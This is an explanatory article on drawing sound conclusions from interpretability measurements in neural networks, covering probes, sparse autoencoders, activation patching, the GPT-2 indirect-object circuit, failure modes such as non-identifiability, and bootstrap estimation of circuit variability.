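# Drawing reliable conclusions from noisy measurements inside neural networks

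## What is measured inside a network, and where the noise comes from

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the steps the trained network takes from input to output, and developers almost never know what they are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sets a practical standard for success: people understand a network when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful.

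A researcher who has a network's weights can print every number it computes. Yet analyses of the same network often disagree, and some methods produce findings even where there is nothing to find. Explaining how this happens requires knowing what the numbers are and what the usual methods do with them.

### Layers, heads and directions

Given the text "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", a language model scores every possible next word, and the sensible continuation is "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting "Mary" indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The classic model for studying this task is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards.

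The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (each name here is one token), and assigns each token a list of numbers. Layers then revise these lists one after another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes GPT-2 small as having 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head reads from and adds to these running lists, which are called the residual stream. If $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$ and $y_i$ is the sum of that layer's head outputs, the stream after the heads is $x_i + y_i$.

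An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to put on each token up to that point, then copies over a transformed version of the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list at the last position (here, the word "to") into one raw score per word in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and only the gaps between them affect the words' probabilities. A word whose logit is higher than another's by $g$ is $e^g$ times as probable. Every number computed from the first list to the last is called an activation.

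Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several kinds of input, contrary to the early hope that each neuron would represent one thing. Researchers therefore usually measure a direction instead, which is a fixed pattern of weights $v$ across all the activations $x$ at some point in the network. They compute the weighted sum $v \cdot x$ and take a high value to mean that the concept associated with the direction is present.

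Networks seem able to store more concepts than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions that represent these concepts then overlap. For example, three directions in a two-dimensional layer can be at most 120 degrees apart from one another. If only one of the three concepts is present, with strength 1, measuring along each of the other two directions gives −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) instead of the correct value of 0. Superposition still works tolerably as long as few concepts are present at once.

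### What the instruments return

A probe, the simplest instrument, is a small classifier trained to recover a label from a network's activations. The researcher collects activations from many sentences and labels each sentence, for example by whether the giver is the person named first or second. High accuracy means that a classifier of that kind can recover the information from that point in the network. It doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

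A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the original list of activations, $f(x)$ is a much longer list, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training reduces both the gap between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and a penalty on how much of $f(x)$ is active. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a dictionary entry, which researchers call a latent or feature. Training doesn't label the entries, so a person or another AI model looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it.

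*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses two common measures of reconstruction quality, the fraction of the activations' variance that the autoencoder explains and the "loss recovered". In an invented example of the second, the language model's average prediction error is 3.0 when left alone, 8.0 when a researcher sets the layer to zero, and 3.5 when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. Loss recovered is then (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0), or 90 per cent. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because zeroing a whole layer harms predictions so much that it is easy to improve on. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in which reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries replaced the real activations. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

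Unlike probes and autoencoders, which only read activations, ablation changes the network. The researcher overwrites a component's activation with a neutral value and watches the output. The choice of neutral value matters. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output. They instead used the average activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still indicates that a name should come next, but no longer indicates which name occurred twice.

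Activation patching is more selective than ablation. An activation carries many pieces of information at once (the sentence is English, it is about a shop, John comes up twice), and ablation can disturb all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend replacing the activation with its value on a second, slightly different input, so that the patch changes only the information the experimenter chose to vary.

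### The patching score

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of a component $e$ as the output metric on the patched run minus the metric on the untouched run. For a single pair of prompts:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the changed prompt, $M_e(\cdot)$ is the component's value on a given prompt, and $Y$ is the metric. Both terms run the network on the original prompt and differ only in the value of that component.

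For the running example, the usual metric is logit(Mary) − logit(John). Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this difference to the alternatives because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, and because components add to it roughly linearly. Probabilities are less suitable because the same change in a logit can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

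With invented numbers, the procedure for one attention head runs as follows.

1. Run the original prompt. Mary's logit is 14.0 and John's is 10.5, so the metric is 3.5 and Mary is about 33 times as probable as John.
2. Run the changed prompt, "Mary and John went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to", and save the head's output. The right answer is now John, and the metric on this run is −3.3.
3. Run the original prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let everything downstream recompute. Mary's logit is 13.2 and John's is 10.9, so the metric is 2.3 and Mary is only 10 times as probable.

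The score is 2.3 − 3.5 = −1.2. The minus sign means the head's normal output favours Mary. The two prompts differ by 6.8, so this head alone accounts for about 18 per cent of the difference. It also helps to look at the two logits separately, because a patch that merely damaged the network could produce a similar drop in the logit difference. Here Mary's logit fell by 0.8 and John's rose by 0.4.

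Changing the second prompt to "John and Mary went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to" keeps John as the right answer but puts his name first, where Mary stood in the original. If the head carries only a position, something like "the first name is the one to give", its output is the same on both prompts and it scores zero. The same head scored −1.2 with the earlier changed prompt, where the right name came second. Both scores are correct, because a patching score depends on the pair of prompts as well as the component, so papers that use different pairs are measuring different things. Some widely used tools also run the swap in reverse, restoring an original value inside a changed run, so signs and meanings need checking before anyone compares results.

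To find a circuit, researchers average each component's score over many prompt pairs and keep the components that pass a selection rule, such as a cut-off on the size of the average. Suppose the head above scores −1.2, −0.4 and −0.8 on three pairs. Its average is −0.8, so a cut-off of 0.75 includes it in the circuit. Dropping the first pair would change the average to −0.6 and exclude the head. Exact scoring also takes a lot of compute, because it needs two runs of the network per connection per prompt. Many pipelines therefore estimate the score from a gradient, multiplying the slope of the metric by the change in the activation, as if the network were linear between the two values.

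### The circuit of 2022

The task became well known through the work of Wang and colleagues. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. They then traced the influences on that difference backwards from the output, head by head, and proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

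The core of the circuit is a simple procedure: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads detect the second "John". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Some other heads consistently pushed against the right answer. Others, the backup name movers, did the copying only after the researchers had knocked out the regular name movers. The circuit did most of the task but failed the hardest test the researchers set for it, and they left the MLPs largely unexplored.

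Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways and an existing circuit is available for comparison. It reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for GPT-2 small, far below 99.3. The two figures probably count different things, since preferring "Mary" to "John" is easier than ranking "Mary" above every other word in the vocabulary.

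### Where the uncertainty comes from

Repeated measurements inside a neural network hardly vary, unlike in most sciences, where noise means that an instrument gives a different reading each time. GPT-2 small produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences, whenever it processes the same sentence. (A chatbot's answers vary because the software picks at random among likely words after the network has scored them.) The score of −1.2 therefore needs no error bar as a measurement of that head on that pair of prompts with that metric. Uncertainty enters when somebody makes a more general claim or describes the result in words.

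The most familiar source of noise is the choice of inputs. Researchers make claims about a whole population of similar sentences but measure only a sample of them. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the scores differ considerably from one input to the next. This variation is a property of the network, but it creates uncertainty when researchers use an average over a few hundred prompts to estimate the average over all of them. Estimating the scores with gradients adds further error, which exact patching would remove but with more computation.

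Random seeds matter when the measuring tool is a trained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and got substantially different dictionaries of features. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that vary between seeds have little individual effect on the model, and that the low-dimensional subspaces they cover tend to recur. A circuit can also change with the researcher's settings, such as whether activations are replaced with zeros or averages, which changed prompt is used, and whether the cut-off is 0.75 or 0.5, so a published diagram shows the result of one combination of settings.

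Superposition causes a different kind of error. The stray −0.5 in the two-dimensional example would appear on every run, and a researcher who did not know about the overlapping concept would mistake it for a weak signal. Averaging over more sentences does not remove it if the overlapping concept keeps appearing in them.

Autoencoders also leave part of every activation unexplained, a remainder that researchers call dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size. The autoencoder therefore misses structure, not just random noise, and an explanation built only from dictionary entries may leave out something the network relies on.

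A label based on the inputs that activate a latent most strongly is a guess about all the other inputs, and Sharkey and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses until tested. When an AI model correctly labels a component of a famous circuit, the label alone also doesn't show whether it came from the measurements or from the model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of the indirect-object circuit written by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The account gets the outline right, including the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, but it credits the work to Anthropic and gives the wrong title for the original paper, so it seems to be partly remembered from the literature.

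### Four kinds of failure

A larger sample would help with some of these problems and do nothing for others. A position paper by Méloux and others, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a well-known false positive in brain imaging, offers a way to sort them. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. Somebody puts questions to both (what comes out if this head is switched off?) and compares the answers. The error of an explanation $e$ is the average distance $D$ between the network's answer and the explanation's answer, over the questions $q$ that the researcher has chosen:

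$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\,[\,D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer of } e \text{ to } q)\,]$$

The researcher also chooses what kind of explanation to allow, such as single directions or subsets of heads. Errors can then arise in four ways.

*Estimation error* occurs when the quantity is well defined but the estimate is off because of too few prompts, an unlucky seed or too many tests. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for correlation with a label at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about seven will pass by chance even if none is related to it.

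*Misspecification* occurs when even the best explanation the researcher allows fits badly. For example, a network might store the days of the week as points around a circle, while the researcher considers only single directions. Tuesday and Saturday give the same reading along the direction that points at Thursday, and other directions mix up other days. No single direction can represent the circle, however much data the researcher collects.

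*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper's toy network has two internal parts, A and B, which each copy the input, and its output is on if either part is on. Either part alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly when the other is removed. A study that tests only whether the isolated circuit matches the network's output will therefore accept both "the circuit is A" and "the circuit is B", however many inputs it uses.

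A measurement can be accurate and still not support the claim a researcher bases on it. For example, a probe recovers the name "Mary" from a late layer with near-perfect accuracy, and the researcher reports that this layer works out who gets the drink. But the name was in the prompt, so the residual stream may simply have carried it to that layer. More careful work can make the same mistake. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that even when an attention head matters for the behaviour, carries decodable information and has an ablation effect that researchers can reverse, this doesn't establish that the head plays the particular role they named it for.

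Statisticians have long had remedies for estimation error. The position paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and the toy network supports this view fairly well, because its non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect instrument. It is less clear how often real networks resemble the toy network.

### The comparison with neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced most of these difficulties before, with much worse access to brains than researchers have to neural networks. The two fields often use the same methods under different names. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which researchers train a classifier on signals from a brain scanner.

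Researchers can study neural networks under much better conditions than brains. Brain scanners and electrodes sample a small or blurred part of an organ that changes between trials. With a network, researchers can record every unit, repeat the same input as often as they like, and undo any damage by reloading the weights. They can also build a comparison network that lacks the mechanism in question, which nobody can do with a brain. These advantages should make estimation error in particular much easier to control.

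Reading a network's activations exactly does not settle what they mean. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where brain research got stuck for reasons that had little to do with access. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from signals across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. A sharper scanner would decode the category better but would not by itself show which areas the decision depends on. A probe on a language model has the same limitation, even though every activation is known exactly.

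The measured effect of an intervention also mixes the component's own contribution with the response of everything around it. When researchers temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. In language models, the response tends to shrink the measured effect instead, because later components partly make up for the loss after a researcher ablates an attention head. Repeating the ablation does not separate the component's contribution from these responses.

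## Turning an observation into a claim that can be tested

Suppose a researcher runs film reviews through a small language model and finds a direction in layer 8 along which favourable reviews score high and hostile ones score low. If the researcher writes "This looks like a sentiment direction", no experiment could refute it, because the statement is ambiguous. It could mean only that people can sort reviews by their scores, that the model relies on the direction to predict the next word, or that the direction has a specific function, such as recording the writer's verdict.

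The word "feature" adds to the confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the "vehicle" and what it represents its "content". Our researcher has found a possible vehicle, but its content might be sentiment or just the presence of words like "wonderful". On the account the paper adopts, it represents something only if the system uses it to drive behaviour.

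### A sequence of claims

Hu and colleagues offer principles for inferring mechanisms from measurements. Applying them to the sentiment direction gives five claims of increasing strength, each of which needs evidence that the previous one didn't.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that often stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can decode sentiment from layer 8 | Accuracy on new kinds of text, compared with the same method on a network with random weights | Accuracy above chance on more reviews from the same source |
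| The model uses the direction | A change in output when the researcher alters the value along the direction, larger than for random directions | High probe accuracy |
| The direction records the writer's verdict | Effects where that role implies them, and no effects elsewhere | Any effect of an intervention |
| Earlier heads collect the verdict and later heads turn it into word choice | Interventions on several parts, with measurements in between | A diagram of parts that each matter on their own |
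| The account holds across seeds, tasks and models | The same analysis on each of them | One model and a few chosen examples |

Researchers can easily mistake evidence that a network uses a component for evidence of what the component does, because intervening on it produces an impressive effect whether or not they have identified its role. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation that the component supposedly performs, then work out where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Far fewer results would fit the claim "the direction records the writer's verdict" than the claim "the direction matters", which is consistent with any effect at all.

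Their example for organisation comes from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already planned, neural activity in both hemispheres of a motor-planning area predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded that it contributed little.

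Whether a claim generalizes can depend on the level at which it is stated. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models keep roughly the same algorithm for a task across training and model size, although different components carry it out. A claim about the algorithm would therefore generalize even though a claim about one particular head would not.

The idea that a single direction captures sentiment is itself a hypothesis. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after they excluded every neuron that individually responded to the task. The equivalent check here is to remove that direction and see whether a new probe can still recover sentiment from what remains.

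All five claims also depend on how the researcher measured, so a testable claim has to name the inputs and the output metric.

### Information that is present but unused

Two studies from 2020 showed that high probe accuracy can be very poor evidence that a network relies on the information being probed. Researchers in the late 2010s had often inferred reliance from accuracy.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version, they kept only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on separate sentences in both tenses, where guessing would score 50 per cent. In one typical design, the probe reached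 82.8 per cent on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent on one trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, which had already been trained on other text. With random embeddings instead, tense accuracy in networks trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even then, networks whose task didn't require tense encoded it about as well as comparable networks. In a simpler test on strings of letters, the task depended only on the first letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although it did worse on smaller networks. Networks with spare capacity apparently encode a good deal of information that their task doesn't require.

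In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a piece of information, by deleting it from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words, which it had done with about 94 per cent accuracy before the deletion. They compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

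| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that could be decoded from BERT but made no difference to its performance. A probe identified phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, yet deleting that information did no harm. Parts of speech did matter, since deleting them hurt performance far more than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that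 many at random did nearly as much damage.

The study found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but it tested only six properties, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the procedure. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3. The conclusion that BERT does not use phrase boundaries is therefore too broad. Elazar and colleagues also point out that earlier layers may already have used the information.

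Recent work has found the same gap in networks where researchers know exactly which quantities the task involves. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on those versions. But blocking attention to the matching open bracket reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

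When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities from which the second layer computes its attention, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine it. Their evidence shows that the network can do without these directions in one place, but not that it never uses them.

The gap also appears in larger models. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested language models on sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where the reader must work out who would be leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe was right every time and the model itself was right 79.2 per cent of the time, so judging the model by the probe would have overestimated its performance.

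Inspecting a probe more closely is not enough to show what affects the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that affected behaviour, and the researchers had to ablate features to find out which did.

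Activations can also influence a model's answer when a probe decodes that answer from them poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, but a probe recovered the total count from them poorly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from those positions, but changing the activations no longer affected the answer. Each position probably contributes local information to a total that the model assembles elsewhere. Low probe accuracy may therefore mean that the researcher probed for the wrong quantity.

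Probes are still useful for narrowing a search. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, and found that interventions along one direction had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe along that direction was perfectly accurate at that layer, but it narrowed the search only to layers 0 through 15 and did not show whether an intervention would work.

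Williams and colleagues recount a dispute in which this kind of criticism led to better evidence. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described the result as extracting a model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the probes often picked up features that only correlated with truth in the training data, and that a belief has to drive behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened along the directions their own probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the models use those directions, but whether to call what they found "belief" depends on further criteria.

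### Three choices that define the question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a compact way to state a research question. The researcher chooses the questions the explanation must answer and their weights ($\mu$), the set of admissible explanations ($\mathcal{E}$), and how to score a wrong answer ($D$). The expected error described earlier is the weighted average of $D$ over those questions, $L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}[D]$, and the best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest expected error.

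For a sentiment probe, each question has the form "what is the label of the review that produced these activations?" The admissible explanations are linear classifiers, and $D$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the probe mislabels 120 of 1,000 new reviews, its estimated error is 0.12, or 88 per cent accuracy. Even an error of zero would not show whether the network uses the sentiment information, because none of the questions is about what would happen if somebody changed the activations.

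For a circuit, the possible explanations are subsets of the network's components, and the circuit's output is what remains after the researcher ablates everything outside it. A small change in the question can greatly change the measured error. Suppose the full network gives logit differences of 3.0 and 4.0 on two prompts, while the circuit gives 4.0 and 3.0. The error is zero if the question is about the average over the prompts, but if it is about each prompt separately, the average absolute error is 1.0, which is large for differences of this size.

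Adding interventions to the questions can also separate explanations that otherwise tie. In the toy network described earlier, where A and B each copy the input and either can turn the output on, "the circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" tied. Suppose the researcher also asks what the output is when A is forced on and when B is forced on. The real output is on in both cases. The circuit with only A wrongly gives "off" for forced B whenever the input is off. If the input is off half the time and all three questions count equally, its error is (0 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.17. The circuit with only B has the same error, and the circuit with both parts makes no errors.

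This scheme makes a researcher's choice of questions visible, but it doesn't prevent them from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. According to the position paper, not every author needs to write out the symbols, but all should be able to name the three choices if asked.

### Exploring and confirming

A researcher who finds a sentiment direction has probably tried several layers and datasets and noticed the combination that worked. With 12 layers and three datasets, there would be 36 comparisons. If there were nothing to find and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5 per cent significance test would be $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or about 84 per cent. The score that led the researcher to the direction therefore can't also be used as evidence for it.

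A confirming run needs new data, and the researcher should write down the following before looking at the results:

- **Data.** The kinds of text, the number of examples and the rules for excluding any. New reviews from the same website would share the quirks of the old ones.
- **Metric.** The exact output to measure, and whether to average before or after comparing.
- **Threshold.** The smallest effect that would support the claim. With enough examples, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant.
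- **Rival explanations.** At least one that could have produced the original observation and implies a different result in the new test.
- **The result that would count against the claim.** If the researcher can't name one, the claim isn't ready to test.

Some researchers worry that this kind of formality would stifle a young field. Olah and Jermyn make the fullest case for this in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), a note on the Transformer Circuits site. They argue that interpretability has no settled measures yet, so researchers can measure something rigorously without knowing whether it tracks the property of interest. Their own team had this problem when it changed how it trained sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising, but the researchers realised they were misleading when they later inspected individual features.

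They also doubt that researchers know which hypotheses to test. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing theories of why the Sun shines would not have considered nuclear physics. At that stage, they argue, looking closely at rich data is more useful than reducing it to one number. To judge whether such observations can be trusted, they propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope, for example, needed no error bars. Their example from neural networks is the pattern of weights between curve-detecting neurons in the image model InceptionV1.

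Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy" to fool oneself this way. Some heat maps that supposedly show which parts of an image a network relies on look highly structured mostly because the image itself is structured. The same doubt applies to the sentiment direction, since the reviews already contain many emotional words.

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers label exploratory findings as exploratory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work that generates hypotheses from its framework, so a striking observation can be published without meeting any threshold, provided nobody presents it as a tested result. But choosing a bad metric in advance doesn't improve it, so a sensible confirming run would also include reading some of the data, such as the fifty reviews that the direction gets most badly wrong. Striking structure mainly shows that something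 is there, just as Hooke's drawings were good evidence that cells exist but didn't show what cells do.

### The sentiment claim, rewritten

The researcher now keeps the direction from the exploratory work unchanged and replaces the notebook entry with three claims. The numbers below are invented, and another researcher could reasonably choose different thresholds, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

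The **decodability** claim is that scores along the direction separate favourable from unfavourable statements outside film reviews. The main rival explanation is that the direction only tracks emotional words. The test uses 400 sentences about restaurants and hotels in which the strongest emotional word suggests the opposite of the sentence's verdict, such as "there wasn't a single bad dish" and "hardly the paradise they promised". Accuracy should be at least 80 per cent if the claim is right, and well below 50 per cent if the rival is right, because the emotional words would push scores the wrong way. A result near 50 per cent would count against both.

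This rival explanation is plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers. The probes did well above chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment.

One testable claim is that the model relies on the sentiment direction when it completes "I would" with "recommend" or "avoid". Suppose the metric, logit(recommend) − logit(avoid), averages 2.0 after favourable reviews and −2.0 after hostile ones, a gap of 4.0. The researcher takes a favourable review and replaces its value along the direction with the value from a hostile one. If the claim is right, the metric should fall by at least 1.2, or 30 per cent of the gap, while equally large changes along random directions should move it by less than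 0.2. If later layers get sentiment from somewhere else, the swap should do little more than a random change. A small effect would count against the claim as stated, though self-repair in later layers could also produce one.

The claim about the direction's role is that it records the writer's own verdict. The rival claim is that it sets the general tone of whatever comes next. To separate them, the researcher uses reviews in which opinions differ, such as "The critics adored it. I was bored throughout." Raising the value along the direction should make the model more likely to continue "I would" with "recommend". If the direction records only the writer's verdict, the same change should barely affect whether the model continues "The critics" with "praised" or "panned". The researcher sets the limit for this second shift at a quarter of the first. If the direction sets the tone, the two shifts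 should be similar in size. In that case, the researcher can still report that the model uses the direction, but should call it a tone direction.

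## Estimating how much a result varies

Suppose the researcher runs the sentiment swap on 200 new reviews and the logit difference falls by 1.3 on average, which is above the threshold of 1.2. Another 200 reviews might have given 1.1, so the researcher can't judge whether the claim holds without some estimate of how much the average varies from one sample of reviews to another.

The usual way to estimate this variation is the bootstrap, which treats the collected inputs as a stand-in for the population they came from. The researcher draws 200 reviews at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so some reviews appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. They recompute the average on this new set, repeat the procedure a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. If the range runs from 0.9 to 1.7,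 the data are compatible with a true average fall smaller than the threshold, and the researcher needs more reviews.

For a simple average, a formula gives nearly the same range. If the scores have standard deviation $s$ across $n$ inputs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. Consider an edge, the usual name for a connection between two components, whose patching score averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50:

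$$n = 100:\quad 0.10 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.10 \pm 0.098$$

$$n = 1{,}000:\quad 0.10 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{1{,}000}} = 0.10 \pm 0.031$$

With 100 inputs, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.198, so the edge could be negligible or twice as important as it looks. With 1,000 inputs, it runs from 0.069 to 0.131. A circuit is a set of edges rather than an average, so there is no comparably simple formula for how much it varies. Researchers have to rebuild the circuit many times and compare the results.

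### Rerunning the whole analysis

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a problem of statistical estimation and recommend at least 100 bootstrap datasets. A fairly complete check of one circuit goes like this:

1. Fix every setting and find the circuit on the original data.
2. Draw 100 bootstrap datasets and repeat the whole pipeline on each, from scoring the edges to selecting the circuit. Re-evaluating the original circuit on new data would miss any variation in which edges the pipeline selects.
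3. Return to the original data and change one thing at a time: the random seed, the wording of the prompts, the changed prompt used for patching, the neutral value, the output metric, the rule for averaging scores, and the cut-off.
4. Report the spread of everything the claim depends on, such as the circuit's size, its error, how often each edge appears and how much the circuits overlap. Include the runs that failed or returned no circuit.

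The bootstrap step often takes little compute. An edge's score on a given pair of prompts never changes, so a researcher who stores the individual scores only has to repeat the averaging and selection.

If many prompts share a template, or many reviews concern the same film, the researcher should resample whole groups, because near-copies make a dataset look more informative than it is. Resampling can't show how the result would change on kinds of input that nobody collected.

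A hundred circuits form 4,950 pairs, but the overlaps of these pairs are not independent, because each circuit belongs to 99 pairs. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) therefore resamples whole runs rather than pairs when calculating intervals.

### How fast methods approximate the patching score

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting the separate inputs to each attention head. At two runs per edge per prompt, exact scores for 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs, so most circuit studies estimate the scores with gradients instead.

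The straight-line estimate described earlier is called edge attribution patching (EAP) when researchers apply it to edges:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{EAP}}(e) = \big(M_e(x') - M_e(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_{M_e} Y(x)$$

$\nabla_{M_e} Y$ is the slope of the metric with respect to the value sent along the edge, and the other symbols mean the same as in the exact score. Scoring every edge in the network takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes together.

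The straight-line assumption fails when the slope changes along the way. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, takes the average slope over $K$ steps between the two prompts. The points in between are numerical blends of the prompts' input embeddings, not real sentences. With $x^k = x + \frac{k}{K}(x' - x)$ and $M_e^k$ as the value at step $k$:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{IG}}(e) = \big(M_e^K - M_e^0\big)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{M_e} Y(x^k)$$

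Some papers run the path from the changed prompt to the original, which reverses the sign.

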